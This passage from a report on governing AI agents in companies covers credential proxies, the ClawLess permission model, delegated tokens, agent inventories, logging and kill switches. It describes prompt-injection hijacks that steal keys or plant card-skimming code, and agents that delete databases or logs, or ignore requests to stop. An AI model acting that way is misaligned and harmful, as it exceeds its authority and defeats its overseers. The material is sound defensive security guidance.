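5. The cloud provider checks the key and deploys version 42.
6. The proxy passes the provider's reply back to the agent.

With this design, the credential theft in Anthropic's February exercise would have delivered only a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.

The proxy could still leak the key if it filled in the placeholder for every destination. A hijacked agent could then send a request to the attacker's website, and the proxy would add the real key. Each placeholder therefore has to work for only one service. The proxy also has to decrypt requests to check and change them, so programs in the sandbox must be set up to trust it. Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, require a signature calculated from the key instead of the key itself, so the proxy has to produce that signature.

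A hijacked agent can misuse the requests that the proxy allows, even when the proxy works perfectly. The agent could add code to the shop that copies customers' card details, call the result version 43 and ask for a deployment. The request would be permitted and go to the right address, so the proxy would add the key. The malicious code would then run on the shop's servers, perhaps with access to the shop's own database password. Preventing this requires reviewing the code, because the proxy checks only the request.

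The agent can also ask the user for the key. The Model Context Protocol, the standard behind many connectors, has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password, although the protocol's rules advise against this. If the user pastes the cloud key into the conversation, the agent has the credential it was supposed to work without.

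The design still greatly reduces what an attacker gains. A stolen key would let the attacker log in from anywhere and do everything the key allows until someone replaces it. Without the key, the attacker can act only through the agent, within the proxy's rules, and while the agent stays hijacked.

### ClawLess: credentials an agent can use but not read

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to turn this separation into a formal rule. They assume that an agent can attack any security mechanism and will eventually be tricked into doing so. Their system gives each file, program and network connection a set of permissions. These include familiar ones, such as Read and Write, and one called Visible, which lets an agent refer to something without seeing its contents.

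The rule for credentials is

∀*e*, Credential(*e*) ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = Visible

The agent's only permission for any credential is Visible. It can't read the credential, so it can't repeat it to an attacker. It also can't change the credential, for instance by replacing the developer's key with an attacker's.

ClawLess applies the same limit to scripts that the agent downloads. These run in a smaller sandbox, and another rule prevents anything in it from having more permissions than the agent. A program called a solver checks a proposed configuration against the rules, so it would catch the mistake if an administrator accidentally gave scripts permission to read a key. The running system enforces the rules by intercepting requests to the kernel.

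ClawLess lets an agent read sensitive files other than credentials, but once it has read one, it can't send anything over the network. Credentials have a separate permission because the agent needs the network to use them.

ClawLess doesn't explain how a credential the agent can't read gets into a request. It translates Visible into operations such as looking up a file's details, which don't log anyone in, so a real system would still need something like the credential-adding proxy. Lu and colleagues also report no tests of how well ClawLess resists attacks or how much it slows an agent down. They assume the software enforcing the rules has no flaws, though they acknowledge that no such software exists. ClawLess therefore states precisely what a credential system should guarantee, but provides little evidence about how well one would work.

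### Three blast radii compared

The choice of credential can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose hostile instructions hijack the shop developer's agent, and the agent has only one of three kinds of access. The first is her full cloud login. The second is a one-hour token that can read and change code in a single repository. The third is a connector that can look up and edit orders but has no delete action, and a proxy holds the connector's credential.

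| Agent's access | What it could copy | What it could damage | What an attacker could steal for later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cloud login | Everything in the account, including the customer database | The same, and any backups in the account | The login, which works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| One-hour token for one repository | The code in that repository | Code and branches in that repository | The token, which works for at most an hour |
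| Connector without a delete action | Any order it can look up | The contents of any order | No credential |

The full login is the most dangerous credential, partly because it may let an attacker create new keys that still work after the login expires.

An agent can do more damage with the token than the token's permissions suggest. If the company automatically deploys whatever reaches the repository's main branch, permission to change the code is also permission to change the live shop. The code may also contain passwords, as many of the private projects exposed after the Nx attack did. A token for one repository is much safer if that repository contains no secrets and a second person has to approve changes before deployment.

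Without the delete action, the hijacked agent can't delete orders, but it can still make bad edits. It could mark every order as cancelled, which might be as bad for the shop as losing them. Limiting the number of edits would reduce the damage. If the shop has 50,000 orders and the connector allows 100 edits an hour, an hour-long attack can affect at most 0.2% of them.

These limits work only if the agent can't bypass the connector. If it also has the developer's full cloud login, it can still delete the whole database, however safe the connector is.

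### Who is accountable?

Clinton places Anthropic's agents at one of two ends of a range. At one end, an agent such as his incident-response agent has a service account, with a single purpose, as few permissions as possible and no person's identity attached. At the other end, an agent uses a person's credentials. An employee who uses Claude Cowork on her laptop is accountable for what it does with her login, as she is for anything else done with that login. In between, an agent uses a person's identity in systems the person isn't watching, and Clinton argues that this makes accountability ambiguous.

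Accountability can also be unclear, whether an agent has its own account or uses a person's. Bradshaw's purchasing agent has a service account, but no person answers for what it does. Many local agents use a person's credential with little supervision. An employer can declare the employee responsible, but the records won't show whether she or the agent acted. NIST says this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who took an action, which is especially important for financial transactions and health information.

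A delegated token can let a service record both the agent that acted and the user it acted for. OAuth's token exchange extension can produce a token that names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent deletes a file for a developer, the service's log then shows that the agent did it on the developer's behalf. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents a related framework in which users can restrict the authority they pass to an agent while keeping a clear chain of accountability.

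With both names, a service can also allow only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take, much like the double check on writes in OpenAI's Windows sandbox. If the developer is allowed to delete a repository but her agent isn't, the agent's attempt to delete it fails. The salesperson's request for a colleague's salary also fails, because the salesperson isn't allowed to read the salary files, even though the agent is.

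All this works only if the agent can't reach the developer's ordinary login. If it can, it may use that login instead, and the log will again show only her name.

Delegated tokens can remove the uncertainty about who did what, but Clinton is right that delegation leaves responsibility ambiguous. At PocketOS, such a token would have shown which agent deleted the database and for whom, but not whether Railway was at fault for how it designed its tokens and deletions. A token also can't show what the user meant. When the agent in Yang and colleagues' tests proposed deleting a colleague's files, a token could have correctly identified the user and the agent without showing whether the user had authorised that deletion.

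Agents that call other agents are harder to trace. WorkOS, which sells login software, says OAuth can handle one agent acting for one user, but treats an agent that starts a second agent, which then calls a third, as a different case. NIST regards such chains as an open question. Anthropic's incident-response agent created a short chain when it asked another agent to write a fix. The final system in a chain must be able to identify who made the original request, and each agent should pass on no more authority than the next one needs.

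More detailed records also reduce users' privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a woman asking an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information. But if each one receives the same identifier for her along with a description of the task, someone could combine their records and learn all of it. Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it.

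### Where the standards stand

The main parts of OAuth already exist, including DPoP, RAR and token exchange. In August 2026 NIST still described several additions as emerging:

- **Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant** lets a company's own login system vouch for an employee when an agent connects to another service. The company can then control the connection centrally, without relying on each employee's decision to click "allow".
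- **Transaction Tokens** carry information about the original request through a chain of services or agents, and can help reduce the authority passed on at each step.
- **Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE)** gives running programs identities that work across different systems.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth and WIMSE, discussed agents at its meeting in San Francisco in November. According to Flanagan, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on the distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which OAuth has not always made clearly. If a developer runs five copies of Claude Code, a service that receives only the software's name can't identify which copy deleted a file. Another session covered delegation and how to trace agents' actions.

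NIST is still working out what its project on agent identity and authorization should do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project in February 2026. The project's aims include tracing an action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the proposal received more than 600 formal responses.

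By November NIST had published a summary of those responses but not a draft description of the project. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, was still asking for comments to help decide its scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.)

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. They cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). A company can therefore start using short-lived, narrow tokens now, but there is no finished NIST guide to identifying agents yet.

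### What holds adoption back

Many older systems don't offer narrow permissions. NIST notes that an API key often gives access to everything a service can do, and that permissions tied to job roles tend to grow over time. A proxy can limit what an agent does with a broad key by refusing some requests. This is fairly easy if every action has its own web address, as in many modern services. It is much harder with a database that accepts free-form commands, because the proxy has to work out what each command will do.

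Separate credentials also take work to set up. If 50 developers each use eight services, giving each developer's agent its own account on every service means creating 400 accounts. Someone then has to choose permissions for each account and remove it when the developer leaves. Bradshaw's imaginary team skipped this work by reusing an existing account. NIST argues that, for consumers, the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The FIDO Alliance, a standards group for logins, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to their users.

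The hardest obstacle is that nobody knows in advance what some tasks will require. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, then asks it to summarize the issue. The system could clear the agent's context and choose new permissions based only on the new request. This is secure because it removes any hostile text the agent has read, but it also removes everything useful. If the system keeps the context, the hostile text may influence which permissions it chooses. They suggest writing permissions in a language precise enough for a program to calculate how each addition changes the agent's total access.

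Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on agents' authority as one of eleven unsolved research problems, and find that most existing defences rely on a model's judgement instead.

An agent could instead ask the user whenever it needs more access, but frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. The agent would make fewer requests if it asked for a token rather than for approval of each command. A developer whose task involves three services could approve three one-hour tokens at the start, each limited to the relevant project, and let the agent run hundreds of commands with them. If it then needed a fourth service, she would have only one more request to consider.

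## How can a security team govern agents that are already in use?

Sandboxes and narrow tokens protect a company only if its employees' agents use them, and employees often install agents before the security team knows about them. If the company decides not to ban these agents, the team first has to find out which ones are running.

### Finding the agents

In February 2026 Microsoft published searches for finding OpenClaw on computers that run its Defender security software. Each one looks for a different trace.

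| What the search looks for | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Programs or commands containing "openclaw" or one of its two earlier names | The computer, the account and the full command | Renamed copies, and computers without Defender |
| Commands that install skills from ClawHub | Which skills people installed, with the rarest first | Skills that someone copied in by hand |
| Shells and download tools that OpenClaw started | Commands that may be part of an attack | The reason for the command, which is often harmless |
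| Network ports that OpenClaw opened | A control page that outsiders may be able to reach | Where the agent sends data |
| Outside apps with powerful permissions in company accounts | Who published the app and how many users agreed to it | Agents that use an employee's own session |

None of these searches uses sign-in records directly. Those records can show an unfamiliar device logging in to a work account, which might mean an agent is running on someone's home computer. They show much less about an agent on an employee's usual laptop, because the agent can use a session the employee has already opened.

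Some installations are visible from outside the company. Bitsight, a security company, found 679 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. A company can scan its own internet addresses for exposed installations, but the scan will miss any agent that accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

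Microsoft has since added a general inventory of local agents to Defender. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) says it recognises more than 20 types, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Each entry shows the agent's user, computer and connectors, and whether it runs without approval prompts. Microsoft counts one agent for each combination of user, computer and type. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, it therefore appears as one entry, which doesn't show which of those folders contains a production password.

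The inventory covers only supported agents on computers enrolled in Defender and requires one of the more expensive licences. Shteinberg mentions Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation lists only Windows. Microsoft (2026) says administrators can also use Intune, its device management service, to block common ways of running OpenClaw.

Defender can stop some attacks on the agents it finds, but *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) describes the range of protected agents as narrow. Some agents can't report their activity to Defender, so Defender inspects the traffic between them and the model. This doesn't work for agents that use certain connection methods (Appel, *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*).

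A team that thinks it knows about every agent should still search. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a team that searches well will find more agents and may then have good reason to be confident. Token Security, which sells tools for this work, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

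### Working out what each agent can reach

The security team needs to know whose access each agent has. Claude Code may have access to only one test project when a trainee runs it, but may be able to delete the company's main database when a senior engineer does.

Defender maps each agent to its computer, its user and the cloud resources the user can reach. In Shteinberg's example, the ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own, but its user's Amazon account gives it a path to stored files, servers and an encryption key. Microsoft provides one search that ranks users by how many resources they can reach, and another that traces paths to resources marked as critical. The second is usually more useful, since one customer database can matter more than 500 test folders.

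These maps show what an agent could reach, not what it has done. They can also miss credentials that aren't recorded in the company's systems. The token in the PocketOS incident belonged to an outside hosting company and was in an unrelated file, so a map of the company's cloud permissions could easily have left it out. The team still has to ask users what keys they keep on their laptops, or search the laptops for them.

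The security team should record the results in a register that lists each agent's owner, user, accounts, data and connectors. Six national security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend such a register in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

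A security team can easily refuse access to an agent that has its own key, but this is much harder when the agent uses an employee's login. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 31% of surveyed organisations let agents operate under human identities, and 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, commissioned the survey.

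Many agents also have no clear owner. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a clear owner.

### Anthropic's four questions

A team that finds hundreds of agents can't examine them all at once. Shteinberg suggests an alert for any new agent with a risky configuration, such as running without approval prompts, on the computer of someone with privileged access. For a closer assessment, Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic uses:

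1. What untrusted content does the agent take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is its blast radius, judged by both how much it could affect and how serious the harm would be?
4. What can the security team observe, and can it tell the agent's actions from the user's?

Clinton applies them to Anthropic's incident-response agent, the one that later asked another agent to write a fix. He says it took in no untrusted content, because it read only Anthropic's own logs and Slack messages. Its short list of permissions limited the damage it was expected to be able to do, and the company's central security log recorded every action.

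The first answer may be too optimistic, because production logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web addresses they request, and an attacker could put instructions in that text. Whether that was possible here depends on what Anthropic's logs contain.

Clinton also says that a team should quickly approve an agent exposed to no untrusted content, because it has almost no agent-specific risk. This advice is reasonable for prompt injection but not for mistakes like the PocketOS deletion, so the second and third questions matter even when the answer to the first is "none".

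### The questions applied to a coding agent

Suppose the developer of the online shop runs a coding agent on her laptop with her full permissions, including her cloud login for the live shop. The security team then makes three changes:

- Network: the agent can contact only the package registry, the company's code host and a proxy for the live shop.
- Credentials: the agent can no longer reach her cloud login. It gets an account that can read the shop's error logs and request a deployment, which a second engineer must approve.
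- Logging: the harness sends her requests, the agent's tool calls and any blocked connections to a server that the agent can't change.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Web pages, packages, bug reports and other people's code | Mostly the same, apart from pages on blocked sites |
| Actions and identity | Anything she can do, in her name | Changes to the project, reading error logs and requesting deployments, with the last two under its own name |
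| Blast radius | The live shop, the customer database and any backups she can delete | The project's code and the error logs, which it might still leak through an allowed site |
| Observability | Programs and connections recorded under her account | The request behind each action, with the agent's production activity recorded separately |

The first answer barely changes, because a developer's work involves text and code from strangers, but the other three change a great deal. Most of the reduction in the damage an agent could do comes from the credentials.

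Each change would do much less alone. With only the network limit, the agent could still use her login to damage the live shop through the proxy. With only the new account, it could still send the source code to any website. Better logs alone would record exactly how the agent deleted the database, but wouldn't prevent the deletion.

Clinton recommends using the questions to find the conditions under which a team would approve an agent. In this example, the team might refuse the first set-up and allow the second. The six agencies are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out even the second set-up.

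### Introducing an approved version in stages

Anthropic normally enables an agent for a small group first, watches its logs, and then gives more people access. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually, and reducing both after failures.

People who already use an unapproved agent are a sensible first group to move to an approved one. They know what they need it for, and each person who switches leaves one fewer unmanaged agent. The team could begin with ten of them working only on test systems. Before adding production access, it could check that the agents' logs arrive, that the off switch works and that the rules don't block too much ordinary work.

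An agent that does well in a trial may still fail in wider use, because early users may be more skilled than later ones and some failures appear only at a larger scale, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. A new model can also behave differently with the same permissions, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did, so a major model update is a good reason to go back to testing with a smaller group.

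### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

An approved agent may not stay within its limits if every user can change them. In May 2026 OpenAI described the settings it uses for Codex inside the company:

- Users can choose a read-only sandbox or one that lets Codex write in its workspace. They can't choose full access.
- Codex can contact expected sites, can't contact blocked ones such as Pastebin (a site for sharing text), and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages.
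- Some common commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, such as one that lists proposed code changes. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval.
- Codex accepts only a login to OpenAI's company workspace, so an employee can't switch to a personal account that the security team doesn't manage.

The command rules require care because an allowed command runs outside the sandbox's limits. One of OpenAI's examples allows `kubectl get`, which reads information from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The command changes nothing, but it can print passwords stored in Kubernetes if the user's account has permission to read them. A safer rule would list the kinds of information the agent may request.

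OpenAI distinguishes between requirements, which users can't override, and ordinary configuration. In its published examples, the permitted sandbox modes and network policy are requirements, while login and logging settings are in a configuration file. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) warns that during a session, users can change the defaults their employer sets in a managed configuration file. An administrator who wants to guarantee logging has to add a hook to the requirements.

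Even the requirements may not always apply. PromptArmor quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that Codex applies them "on a best-effort basis" and continues without them if it finds no valid file. Sending out the settings doesn't prove that every computer received them, so a security team should check by trying to turn on full access from an ordinary employee's laptop.

Administrators can set different rules for different groups. OpenAI tests separate configurations for different teams, and PromptArmor suggests stricter settings for people who don't need every feature. An office worker might need Codex to operate desktop programs but have no reason to let it control a browser.

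### Linking an action to the request behind it

Ordinary security records show that a program started, a file changed or a connection took place, but not why. Codex can also record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, connector use, and connections that the network policy allowed or blocked.

Suppose security software reports that Codex deleted a folder on the shop developer's laptop. With both sets of records, an analyst can work backwards:

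1. The security alert gives the time, the computer and the command.
2. The Codex log for that time shows the tool call that ran the command.
3. Earlier entries in the session show what the developer asked for and whether the action had approval.
4. Later entries show what the agent deleted and whether it then tried to contact a blocked site.

If a user asked Codex to remove old build files and it deleted only those, an alert about the deletion needs no further action. If the user asked Codex to fix a spelling mistake, the analyst should look for hostile instructions in whatever Codex read just before the deletion.

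OpenAI uses another AI agent to examine the logs first. The agent gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something more serious. This saves people from reading every log, but the tool results that the triage agent reads may contain the same hostile text that hijacked Codex, so the team shouldn't close a serious alert without a human check.

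OpenAI gives no figures for the results. It doesn't say how many alerts the triage agent handles, how often it is wrong, or whether the rules have reduced incidents. Its account shows that a company can build such a system, but not how well the system works.

Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. A local agent that runs as its user can often edit logs in that user's folders, so its harness should immediately send logs to another machine. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs.

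A company should also check that its logs include local sessions. PromptArmor wrote on 3 May that OpenAI's compliance service didn't cover local use of Codex. Five days later, OpenAI said that Codex activity was available through its compliance platform. An administrator can test this by having Codex run a harmless command on a laptop and looking for it in the company's logs.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

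A security team needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, because telling it in the chat to stop is not enough, as Yue discovered. The team also has to revoke any tokens that an attacker may have copied.

For a hijacked agent on a laptop, a team could work in this order:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network, leaving only the security team's connection, and stop the agent.
2. Revoke the tokens, keys and logged-in sessions that the agent could reach.
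3. Remove permissions that the agent or attacker gave to other apps, and any scheduled tasks they created.
4. Use the logs to find out what the agent changed or sent elsewhere.
5. Rebuild the agent's environment before anyone uses it again.

Two people can do the first two steps at the same time, which matters if the attacker already has the tokens. Microsoft recommends preparing for isolation, credential changes, app permission checks and examination of the agent's files.

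Backups can cause problems during the last step. OpenClaw's `.openclaw` folder includes saved credentials, but its `workspace` subfolder, which holds the agent's working state, does not. Restoring only the subfolder avoids bringing back stolen tokens but could still bring back instructions that an attacker planted there. The team needs a backup from before the attack, or a fresh installation.

The off switch should also be no broader than necessary, or people will hesitate to use it. Claude Cowork lets administrators disable all connectors, remove access from one group, or block changes through a single connector. Clinton advises planning all three before an incident. However, disabling connectors doesn't undo changes already made, and it may not stop a command running on a laptop.

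In the survey for Aembit, 49% of organisations said they contain agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, and 42% by shutting down the environment where the agent runs. The first method also locks out an employee if the agent uses her identity. An agent with its own account is easier to stop because the employee can keep working.

Security teams need a similar process for routinely retiring agents. When an employee leaves or a project ends, someone has to remove the agent's accounts, tokens and scheduled tasks. Only 21% of the organisations in Token Security's survey had a formal procedure for this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, a standard for Australian government bodies, includes secure decommissioning, kill switches and the ability to restore a safe earlier state.

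### How far organisations have got

Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders for its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). It found that 58% of organisations had continuous monitoring of their agents, 40% had a kill switch and 37% could restrict agents to authorised purposes. TechTarget also reports that about 58% of organisations monitor their agents, but it gives 37% as the share that can stop one and attributes both figures to the Cloud Security Alliance.

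The gap between monitoring agents and being able to stop them is therefore 18 percentage points in the Kiteworks survey, not 21, which is still large. But the 60% of organisations without a formal kill switch may still be able to stop an agent by disconnecting a laptop or disabling an account.

A second survey, Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), questioned 459 professionals between April and June. It found that 30% of organisations had a kill switch, although one passage gives 21%, and that 26% restricted agents to authorised purposes. Kiteworks concludes that the gap has widened since its first survey.

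The figures don't establish that. Only 64% of organisations in the second survey had deployed AI, and the others had little reason to have a kill switch. If all the kill switches were at organisations with AI, their share would be 30/64, or about 47%, above the 40% in the first survey. The two surveys also had different samples, so the difference may have nothing to do with progress.

An organisation's kill switch may not work. In Kiteworks's survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. The survey's logging figures are less reliable: 33% sent AI access logs to a central system, but only 29% produced such logs at all. Kiteworks acknowledges the inconsistency.

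In the survey that Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, organisations took hours or days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

Clinton's figure of 67 days to contain an insider incident is an average from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). The average was 81 days a year earlier. Organisations contained only 13% of incidents in less than 30 days. The study didn't measure how long companies take to contain an agent, because it covered 7,490 insider incidents of all kinds at 354 organisations, including those caused by careless employees and thieves with stolen passwords. Still, the figure suggests existing procedures may be too slow for agents, since even a company ten times faster than average would take nearly a week.

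### Privacy, staff time and delays

The logs that best explain an agent's actions also reveal the most about its user. An employee might ask an agent to draft a complaint about her manager or a request for medical leave. Her prompts could also contain customers' personal details, and tool results could include passwords. A central log of all this becomes another valuable target for attackers.

Claude Cowork includes prompt text in its activity stream by default, while Claude Code does so only if an administrator turns it on. Clinton advises companies to hold any privacy review before they start the stream. OpenAI records its own employees' Codex prompts.

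A company could record everyone's commands but reduce the intrusion by storing prompts separately, deleting them after a short period, and allowing access to them only during an investigation. It should also tell employees what it records. Not recording prompts at all would protect privacy better, but an analyst might then be unable to tell whether the user had asked the agent to delete something.

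Reviewing agents' logs takes time, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the logs can be large, repetitive and poorly structured. BeyondTrust's customers generated 1.28 million requested commands in four weeks. If one in a thousand raised an alert and each alert took ten minutes to check, the work would take about 213 hours, too much for one full-time analyst in that period. An alert rate ten times higher would require about 13 analysts.

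Slow reviews also encourage people to use agents without the security team's approval. In a survey reported in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop an agent's deployment. That figure doesn't show that the reviews were wrong, since some of those agents may have been dangerous.

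Even after a security team approves an agent, developers have a reason to move their work to an unmanaged computer if the sandbox keeps blocking a tool they need every day. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network policy blocks or interrupts Codex and where the settings need adjusting. A team can also publish a few standard set-ups that need no individual review, such as an agent that works only on test data in a sandbox, so that it has more time to review agents that need access to production.
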